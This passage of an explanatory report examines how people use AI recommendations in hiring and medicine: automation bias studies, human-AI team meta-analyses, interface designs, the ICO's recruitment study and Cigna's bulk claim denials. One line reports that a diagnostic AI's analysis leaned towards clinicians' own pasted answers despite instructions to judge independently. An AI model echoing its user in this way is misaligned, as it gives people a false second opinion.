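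The case for AI suggestions is weaker when the user can't judge the result or can't undo it with a keystroke, and weaker still when an error would harm someone else. A recruiter can ignore an AI's ranking of 50 applicants, but if she uses it to interview only the top ten, the applicant ranked 11th loses the interview and can't override the ranking.

A suggestion to *add* someone is much safer in this respect. If the tool wrongly flags an applicant as possibly overlooked, the recruiter wastes only ten minutes on a file.

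### Keeping a suggestion optional

Designers can make the alternatives visible. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a hiring prototype in which recruiters can switch to a ranking that takes the model's uncertainty into account. A second table shows candidates the model is especially unsure about, and recruiters can choose how many to see. For close cases, the review of recruiting systems suggests showing a tie, asking for a missing fact, or making no recommendation. If shown as a tie, the applicants with 70 and 71 points would appear side by side.

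The verdict field should start empty, and the recruiter should preferably fill it in before she sees the suggestion. Wilson and colleagues list whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's contribution among the choices a designer has to make. In his own writing, Naaman turns to AI only after he has written down his thoughts.

She also needs easy access to the source material. If each sentence of a summary links to the matching passage in the CV, she can check what the summary contains, but she needs the whole CV to find what the summary omits.

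Finally, dismissing a suggestion should take no more effort than accepting it. If the recruiter has to write a reason for inviting an applicant the tool ranked low, she should also have to write one for rejecting him. At two minutes each, reasons for 50 applicants take an hour and 40 minutes, so the employer may decide not to require any, which would at least treat both decisions the same way.

None of these measures helps an applicant whose file the recruiter never opens. The recruiter could open the top six files and four random ones from the other 44. Each of those 44 applicants would then have a 9% chance of being considered, and the employer would gradually learn how many good applicants the ranking misses. Forty people would still go unconsidered in each round. Reading all 50 files at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours.

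### When a recommendation is itself a decision

The ICO's draft guidance defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion or outcome "reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Under this definition, even a video service's recommendations count as decisions, though usually not significant ones.

By contrast, the ICO says in its draft that a decision may be significant because of its effect on behaviour, and gives the example of recommendations that nudge teenagers towards unhealthy eating habits when profiling has identified them as more susceptible. If a decision is significant and no person is meaningfully involved, the legal rules on automated decisions apply. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks examples like this could bring more types of decisions and more industries under those rules.

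When an app recommends food to a teenager, the recommendation is only a suggestion about what to eat, because the teenager can ignore it. But the app has already chosen which teenager to target and what to recommend, and nobody reviewed that choice before it took effect.

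## AI-assisted decisions and how people use the advice

A recruiter making an AI-assisted decision can over-rely on the AI's recommendation by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a recruiter who reads the whole file carefully can also agree with a wrong recommendation because the case is hard.

### Automation bias in the flight simulator

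Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students, which Aviation Today (2000) covered as recent news. Each student steered through eight simulated flights with a joystick while monitoring a map and several gauges for 100 events that required a button press. Half the students also had a computerised aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

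Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students who had only the instruments. Skitka calls these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. An employer that asks recruiters how much they trust a tool may therefore learn little about how often they follow it.

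The aid still raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. The students gave 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed about one time in five.

### What an agreement rate can't show

Suppose a hiring tool recommends "invite" or "do not invite" for 100 applicants, and 80 of its recommendations are right. The recruiter reads every file and responds as follows (the numbers are invented):

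| | Recruiter accepts | Recruiter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Because there are only two possible verdicts, the recruiter reaches the right one whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation. She is therefore right about 82 applicants, two more than the AI alone. She agrees with the AI 90% of the time but catches only six of its 20 errors, or 30%. This 30% is the *c* in the earlier formula for wrongful rejections.

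A manager who knows only that she agrees with the AI on 90 of 100 applicants can't tell how accurate her decisions are. If the AI is right about 80 of the applicants, her accuracy can be anywhere from 70%, if all ten recommendations she rejected were right, to 90%, if all ten were wrong. If she rejected ten at random, she would overturn eight right recommendations on average and be right about only 74 applicants.

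A recruiter who always agrees with the AI isn't necessarily rubber-stamping its recommendations. If the AI were right about every applicant in a hiring round, a careful recruiter would agree with it every time. To judge her, the employer needs to know which recommendations she rejected and what the right decision was for at least some of the applicants.

### How doctors respond to right and wrong advice

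Researchers can learn more by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions this way, with advice from CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the physicians saw the advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

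The most telling cases are those in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first. Physicians who were wrong switched to CORA's right answer 64% of the time, and those who were right kept their answer 65% of the time when CORA was wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so these physicians were exercising some judgement. They still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

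*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in 5,264 readings with AI help, pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis in 82% and changed a wrong diagnosis to a correct one in 9%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced much worse results. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These results probably can't be used to predict how often radiologists are misled at work, because 12 errors in 40 is a high rate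 for a real product and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of diagnostic accuracy, but access to it didn't improve their performance on average because they underweighted its output. Findings also vary across studies of AI that explains its output. Ziadeh and Knoche found that some report strong automation bias and others little or none, even among experts using tools that recommend a single option.

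### Whether people and AI do better together

A recruiter with AI advice can do better than a recruiter without it and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, to make both comparisons. It reports the differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

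In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, from 171). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second difference would be 3.5 points.

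Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict how well a particular hiring tool will work. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. The 2026 result closely matches the 2024 one, which makes it harder to dismiss.

In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

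One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore customised GPT-4 to compare its diagnosis with the clinician's and comment on where they differed. In their trial with 70 clinicians, average scores rose from 75% with conventional resources to between 82% and 85% with the AI. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. The trial found no significant difference between the AI alone and clinicians using it, but only 30 of the AI's solo answers were scored, so the trial could have missed a modest difference.

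In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Access to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, improved the physicians' treatment plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. The physicians exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case with the AI and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. Plans that included everything it suggested would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it.

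That looks like under-reliance, though the scoring may exaggerate it. The automated grader strictly penalized omissions, and physicians may not write down routine advice or follow-up appointments that another doctor would take for granted.

Better decisions also don't guarantee better patient outcomes. In a large trial in ordinary primary care, an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

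Researchers can measure how much AI advice changes hiring decisions, even though hiring has no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis to check those decisions against. Biased recommendations can lead recruiters to make biased choices they wouldn't make on their own. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time when they saw its recommendations.

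### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers have several ways to encourage independent judgement, but most take time, and AI assistance doesn't reliably save any. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found no overall difference in how long clinicians took with and without a language model. In a later trial of GPT-4, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians scored higher on patient-care tasks with the model but took longer.

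The recruiter can record a verdict before the AI's recommendation appears, so that she can't anchor on it and the employer can later see whether it changed her mind. Everett and colleagues tested both orders with clinicians. Those who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, which is not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

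Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant. For 50 applicants, judging first would add about 48 to 77 minutes.

Other evidence gives some support to seeing the advice early. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the AI and the clinician worked in sequence.

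It is still unclear whether making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer protects people from bad advice. The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues was usually right, so seeing its answer early mostly helped. If an employer's tool is less accurate, seeing its answer early might do more harm than good. Average scores also don't show how many of the AI's errors each group caught.

In the trial, clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. The researchers saw signs that the AI's analysis was leaning towards those answers, even though its instructions called for an independent analysis. A hiring tool should therefore compute its recommendation before it receives the recruiter's verdict. Otherwise, she may mistake a repetition of her own opinion for a second opinion.

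### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A tool could show the recruiter the passages in a CV about running a night shift and leave the decision to her. Holmberg and colleagues also describe software that only asks questions about the person's own analysis. If the recruiter wrote that an applicant lacked logistics experience, it might ask whether six years of night shifts in a warehouse count. The researchers expect such questions to keep people more engaged, but they haven't tested this.

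The CORA study suggests that evidence can mislead. CORA showed a verdict with its sources, and physicians rated whether each source supported the verdict. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if they thought a source supported CORA's verdict, compared with 92% if they didn't.

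The last comparison rests on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign how convincing the sources were, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come up on harder questions. Even so, a recruiter may miss a bad recommendation when the tool cites the CV, because a quoted passage can be accurate without justifying the recommendation.

Checking evidence also takes time. If the tool cites three passages per applicant and the recruiter spends a minute on each, 50 applicants take two and a half hours. That may be acceptable if she reads the passages instead of the full CVs, but then she depends on the tool's choice of what to show, as she does with a summary.

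### Explaining the recommendation

The evidence on whether explanations help is contradictory. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

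Feedback may account for some of the conflict. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants received explanations and learned whether their decisions had been right, people working with AI tended to outperform the better of the two working alone. They tended to do worse than that when participants received explanations without feedback. People may need feedback to learn to recognise when a plausible explanation accompanies a wrong answer. However, the reanalysis compares different studies, so it can't prove that feedback caused the difference.

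Recruiters get very little feedback of this kind. They may learn after six months how an appointed manager is doing, but they learn nothing about the applicants they turned down. An employer could partly make up for this with practice files on which several experienced recruiters have agreed on a verdict. An hour with six such files would at least let a new recruiter see the tool make a mistake.

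The type of explanation and the user's expertise also affect how people use advice. Some tools show counterfactuals, which Ziadeh and Knoche define as evidence contrary to the recommendation. In some of the studies they reviewed, counterfactuals led users to spend more time considering the recommendation. Other studies found no benefit and suggested that counterfactuals only added mental effort. Experts can often decide from the raw data and need such explanations less, so it is risky to apply results from crowdworkers to a recruiter with ten years' experience.

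### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence display could help the recruiter decide which files to review. Suppose the tool marks 60 of its 100 recommendations as high-confidence, and 57 of those are right, compared with only 23 of the other 40. Those 40 files contain 17 of the 20 errors, so it would make sense to read them first when she is short of time. Skipping the other 60 would save ten hours at ten minutes a file.

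According to Rajpurkar, AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician was not, while uncertain AI recommendations made clinicians perform worse. He proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing clinicians AI advice only when they are unsure. In hiring, this would turn the 60 confident cases from AI-assisted decisions into automated ones, and nobody would have a chance to catch the three errors among them.

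The approach also requires the AI's confidence to match its accuracy. Wang and colleagues recommend interfaces that show uncertainty, but Wu and colleagues warn that models can't reliably signal it. If the tool showed equal confidence for all 100 applicants, the display wouldn't help the recruiter find the 20 errors. If it showed high confidence in its errors, the display would draw her attention away from them.

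### Asking for reasons on both sides

Requiring reasons for every verdict takes far more time than requiring them only for disagreements. In the example above, at two minutes each, reasons for the ten disagreements would take 20 minutes, while reasons for all 100 verdicts would take three hours and 20 minutes. An employer may therefore require reasons only for disagreements, even though the extra work can discourage people from disagreeing, as the typing requirement did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

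A quicker way to treat both verdicts alike is to require the recruiter to give reasons for ten applicants picked at random, whatever she decides. This also takes 20 minutes, and disagreeing takes her no more work than agreeing. It leaves the other 90 verdicts unexplained, so it wouldn't suit an employer that has to explain every rejection.

There is little direct evidence that writing down reasons improves decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians had to write evidence for and against each diagnosis whether they saw the AI first or second, so the trial didn't test the effect of the writing. Scores for this part barely differed between the two groups. A recruiter can also copy the AI's explanation into the reasons box. Asking for a fact from the file that the AI didn't mention would make that harder.

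### When a person makes a better model worse

If an AI model is more accurate than the person using it, her corrections may do more harm than good. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *r* the share of right recommendations that she accepts, and *c* the share of wrong ones that she catches. For a yes-or-no decision:

joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

She improves on the AI only if the errors she catches outnumber the right recommendations she overturns, that is, if (1 − *a*) × *c* is larger than *a* × (1 − *r*).

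The recruiter in the example accepts 95% of right recommendations and catches 30% of wrong ones. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she raises accuracy to 82%. If the AI were right 95% of the time and her habits stayed the same, she would lower accuracy to just under 92%. With these habits, she improves on the AI's accuracy only when it is below about 86%. In practice her habits would probably change. She might accept more of a better model's advice, but she might also catch a smaller share of its errors if the remaining ones were harder to spot.

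The data support the objection where the AI alone is stronger than the person. In both meta-analyses, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and the physicians using GPT-5.4 scored below many AI systems alone. The CORA study is consistent with this. CORA alone correctly answered 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, or about 88%, while physicians using it averaged 83% on a somewhat larger set.

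But these experiments mostly gave the person and the AI the same written material. A recruiter can phone a former employer or ask an applicant about a gap in a CV, and she may know that the last two shift managers left because of the hours. The experiments provide little evidence of how much such knowledge helps. It's also harder to tell whether a model is "better" in hiring. If the provider tested it against past recruiters' decisions, a high score may partly mean that it has learned their prejudices.

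An employer considering this role should therefore compare the recruiter alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same applicants. Small trials can mislead. In the example, the recruiter caught six errors but overturned four right recommendations, and that difference could easily be luck. The employer would need roughly 2,000 applicants with known right answers to detect a difference of that size reliably, so a provider with many customers is better placed to run the test.

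If the AI alone does better, the employer can change how the recruiter works with it instead of removing her or accepting worse decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that finding is exploratory. The tool could check dates and licences while the recruiter judges whether an applicant can lead a night shift. She could also decide first and then have the AI list what she may have overlooked. Such a list might have helped the physicians in the trial by Wu and colleagues, because many of the good suggestions missing from their plans were already in their chats with the AI.

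## Human approval of decisions about people

A recruiter who approves rejections starts from an outcome the software has already chosen. If she were deciding about the applicant with a score of 58 herself, she would need a reason to either invite him or turn him down, but as an approver she needs a reason only if she overrules the software. The applicant gets the same letter whether she agrees with the rejection, has no evidence to judge it by, or presses "confirm" because the workday is almost over.

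Checking a finished proposal can be harder than making the decision oneself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. The operator can't follow every step, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. It is possible in hiring, because a recruiter can read the CV and form her own view, but if she does so for every applicant, the software saves her little work.

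### What a working review needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes Bainbridge in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on why human oversight of automated decisions often fails. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer can intervene, has the information to evaluate the decision, is free to override it, and intends to do the job properly. The EDPS also asks organisations to provide enough time and training, and to make sure reviewers don't fear the consequences of an override. For someone who approves hiring decisions, this comes to five requirements:

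- Evidence beyond the score. The recruiter needs the CV and the applicant's answers, because "58, do not invite" gives her nothing to check the score against. An explanation of the score is no substitute. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to significantly less accurate choices of treatment.
- Competence. She has to know what the job requires and how the tool tends to fail. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on real cases that the system got wrong.
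- Authority. She can change the outcome herself. When the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.
- Time. She can read the evidence before the next case is due.
- No penalty for disagreeing. An override doesn't count against her, even if the software later turns out to have been right.

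Failing one requirement can defeat the others. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so in their offices the override function was available in the software but not in practice.

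Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a problem with the reviewers' intentions. But management set the targets, and a careful employee would have fallen behind, so the case is at least as good an example of the penalty for disagreeing.

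Even a reviewer with all five may not look for unfairness. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from one that was not, and others saw none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

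### Seventy-two seconds a case

An employer can check the time requirement before it hires a single reviewer. The share of cases that reviewers can properly check is:

share checked = (reviewers × hours each × 60) ÷ (cases × minutes per check)

Suppose software proposes 600 outcomes a day, and two reviewers each have six hours a day to check them. That leaves 72 seconds per case. If a real check takes five minutes, they can check 144 cases a day, or 24%. Checking all 600 would take 50 hours a day, which would require nine reviewers.

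In a true approval workflow, the other 456 cases wait. After five working days the backlog is 2,280 applicants, some of whom are phoning to ask what has happened. A manager who sees this will probably ask the reviewers to speed up. The quickest way to do that is to select all the names and press "confirm", so reviewers can end up rubber-stamping decisions without anyone intending it.

The reviewers could instead look at all 600 files for 72 seconds each. If a five-minute check catches half of the errors in a file, checking 144 files at random catches 12% of all errors, so the quick looks would be better if they caught more than that. They might, because a reviewer can spot a wrong date in seconds. But a quick look is more likely to miss errors that take some knowledge of the job to recognize, as the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests.

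Some files need less than five minutes. If 400 of the 600 are clear enough to settle in 30 seconds each, they take 200 minutes, and the remaining 520 minutes allow five minutes each for 104 of the 200 harder files. Choosing the 400 is difficult. If reviewers assume that a file with a very low score is clear, the applicants whom the model misjudged most badly get the shortest check.

### Why the ICO disagreed with employers

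The ICO published a study of automated recruitment on 31 March 2026 (DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*, 2026). The study gives some idea of how employers handle this problem.

The ICO explains its method in the study's *Introduction*. It looked for employers through web searches and customer case studies on the websites of more than ten tool providers. It then read the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions, and chose a group covering a range of sectors, tools and hiring stages. It contacted 37 employers and held 16 video meetings and 21 email discussions. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also reviewed documents such as privacy notices and risk assessments.

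Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and pick candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making automated decisions. It found that when there were many applications, employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO also didn't count the work of people who had helped configure the scoring as human involvement in the decisions, since they couldn't change the outcome for a particular candidate.

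In one case from the study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers. She is trained to review all the scores, but she starts with the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore as automated decisions. She makes considered decisions about the successful candidates, using the same tool in the same hiring round.

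This manager has nearly everything a review needs, including the candidates' answers, training and the power to approve a candidate rated red, but she doesn't read the red candidates' files. In a contrasting example, which could involve the same software, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, with access to other material such as CVs, before deciding on each one. The ICO accepts the recruiter's review as meaningful involvement.

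The second way of working takes a lot of time. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 139 six-hour days for one reviewer. The ICO acknowledges a tension between efficiency and human involvement, which it saw most clearly when employers were rejecting people.

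The 16 employers are 43% of the 37, but the ICO picked the 37 because they looked likely to be using automated tools, so the share among all employers could be much lower. The ICO stresses that it did not carry out an audit or an investigation, and employers talking to a regulator may describe their process as more careful than it is, which would make 16 too low. The study doesn't name the employers or tools, and it didn't examine what happened to candidates, so it can't show whether any of those marked red deserved an interview.

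Surveys don't settle the question. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Most of the 37 employers would presumably have said the same. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

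### Claim denials at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a much faster approval step at the health insurer Cigna. Its PXDX system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment acceptable. If it isn't, the system proposes a denial, and a Cigna doctor signs it. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. PXDX as described follows a fixed list and needs no AI model, but the doctor is in the same position as the recruiter.

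According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time, and former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

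These reviewers were physicians, and their signatures had legal weight. They lacked the evidence and the time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the cases. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse, and said manual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

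The documents show how fast the doctors worked, but not how many denials were wrong. In one case that ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to cover patient Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of patients would appeal. If that held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 went unchallenged.

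Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of denying thousands of claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". In late March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, which he allowed the plaintiffs to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported.

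No trial has yet tested ProPublica's account. Two named plaintiffs remain in the case after a third left on 12 August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation* (2026) records his dismissal). The two sides were still gathering evidence later that month. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, they asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their brief for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna faces a similar suit in Connecticut. In March 2024 it asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that the suit relied on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

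### Does requiring review make things worse?

Ben Green argues that human oversight policies legitimise faulty algorithms. In his 2022 article, as quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he writes that no empirical evidence shows that oversight improves results, but that requiring it may appear to satisfy legal and philosophical principles. In his view, this gives agencies a loophole to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

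If the agency escapes blame, the reviewer is the obvious person to receive it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. The EDPS shares this worry and wants organisations to respond to a missed error by asking why the reviewer had so many alerts and whether the procedures helped her to step in.

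The case for review is that a person can consider facts the model never received and correct an individual mistake before it does harm. The recruiter in the earlier example caught only six of the AI's 20 errors, but even that would have spared some applicants a wrong outcome. Review also gives the applicant someone who can answer for the decision. On this view, the failures in Poland and Australia happened because organisations denied reviewers time or authority, and the remedy is to provide them.

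Van Terheyden's insurance claim supports both sides. The first doctor's signature made an automatic denial look like a medical judgement, as Green would predict, and when van Terheyden read the letter, he doubted that she had been careful. The outside reviewer, who had the medical record, corrected the error. But patients in both lawsuits are suing Cigna, not its doctors, so the signatures haven't so far shifted the legal blame to the doctors.

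The ICO study provides better evidence for Green's loophole. Employers believed that their managers were making the decisions, so they hadn't put in place the safeguards that the law requires for automated ones. The red candidates would have been better protected if the employer had acknowledged that no person was considering them, although many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

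In practice, the two sides disagree about whether organisations will pay for reviews that work. Employers buy these tools to save labour, and a working review uses up much of the labour saved. This supports Green's position where there are many cases and each is worth little to the organisation, as with a $350 blood test. The argument is less persuasive where there are few cases or errors are costly to the organisation itself.

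The Joint Research Centre's experiments are harder for defenders of human review to answer, because a lack of time or authority doesn't fully explain why the professionals showed no preference for fair recommendations. More time per file would probably help a recruiter notice six years of night shifts, but it may do nothing to correct a pattern that she doesn't see or that suits her employer.

None of this shows that review can't work. The EDPS picked its examples to illustrate failure and doesn't report how many reviews go well. It reports that Spanish police followed the domestic-violence risk tool VioGén in 95% of cases, but they may have done so because they deferred to the tool or because it was usually right. Still, Green's argument is a good reason for an employer to test the scoring tool as if every proposal took effect unread. The EDPS similarly recommends that where reviewers rely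 heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. If a tool is acceptable only because a manager will catch its mistakes, it isn't ready to use unless the employer has measured how many she catches.

### Alternatives to checking every case

An employer that can't check all 600 cases can still choose which ones to check. Suppose the software proposes to reject 420 of the 600 applicants, 60 of them wrongly, and a five-minute check catches half of the wrongful rejections. The reviewers could then use their 12 hours, or part of them, in these ways:

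| What the reviewers read each day | Time | Wrongful rejections caught |
|---|---|---|
| 144 of all 600 cases, at random | 12 hours | 7 |
| 144 of the 420 proposed rejections, at random | 12 hours | 10 |
| 72 proposed rejections, each read by both reviewers | 12 hours | 8 |
| A random sample of 30 proposed rejections | 2.5 hours | 2 |
| Four invented cases with known errors | 20 minutes | 0 |

Reviewing only adverse outcomes is the best use of the time here, though it still misses 50 of the 60 errors. It works better where adverse outcomes are rare. A bank that freezes 20 accounts a day could spend five minutes reviewing each one and finish in under two hours. In hiring, most outcomes are adverse. The company with 10,000 applicants for 100 roles will eventually reject 99% of them, so skipping the successful applicants saves almost no review time.

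The harmful outcome can also be the one that sounds positive, such as "nothing found" in breast cancer screening when the patient has cancer. A recruiter who reviews only proposed rejections knows the software's recommendation for each applicant before she opens the file. If she also reviewed some proposed invitations, without labels showing which were which, she would have to judge each applicant herself, though she would have a few more files to check.

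A second reviewer makes each check more reliable but halves the number of checks. If either reviewer can reverse a rejection and each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. They probably won't be fully independent, since both see the same score and CV. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential form, in which one person checks the other's decision, from a parallel form, in which neither knows what the other decided. The parallel form keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. Van Terheyden's first appeal was sequential, and the second Cigna doctor upheld the first one's decision. An employer with only 12 hours of review time a day would do better to reserve second reviewers for the hardest or most serious cases.

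Random samples are mainly useful for measuring how often the software is wrong. A sample of 30 proposed rejections a day covers 600 in 20 working days, and about 86 of those will be wrong. The EDPS warns that organisations usually review samples after the decisions have taken effect, and that these reviews don't protect people outside the sample. An employer could partly avoid the problem of late review by holding back all of a day's letters until someone has read the sample. If three of the 30 CVs were blank because of a software fault, the employer could stop the other letters too.

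A random sample can include very few people from small groups. If 2% of rejected applicants have foreign qualifications, a month's sample includes only about 12 of them, too few to reveal any but the most obvious problems. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

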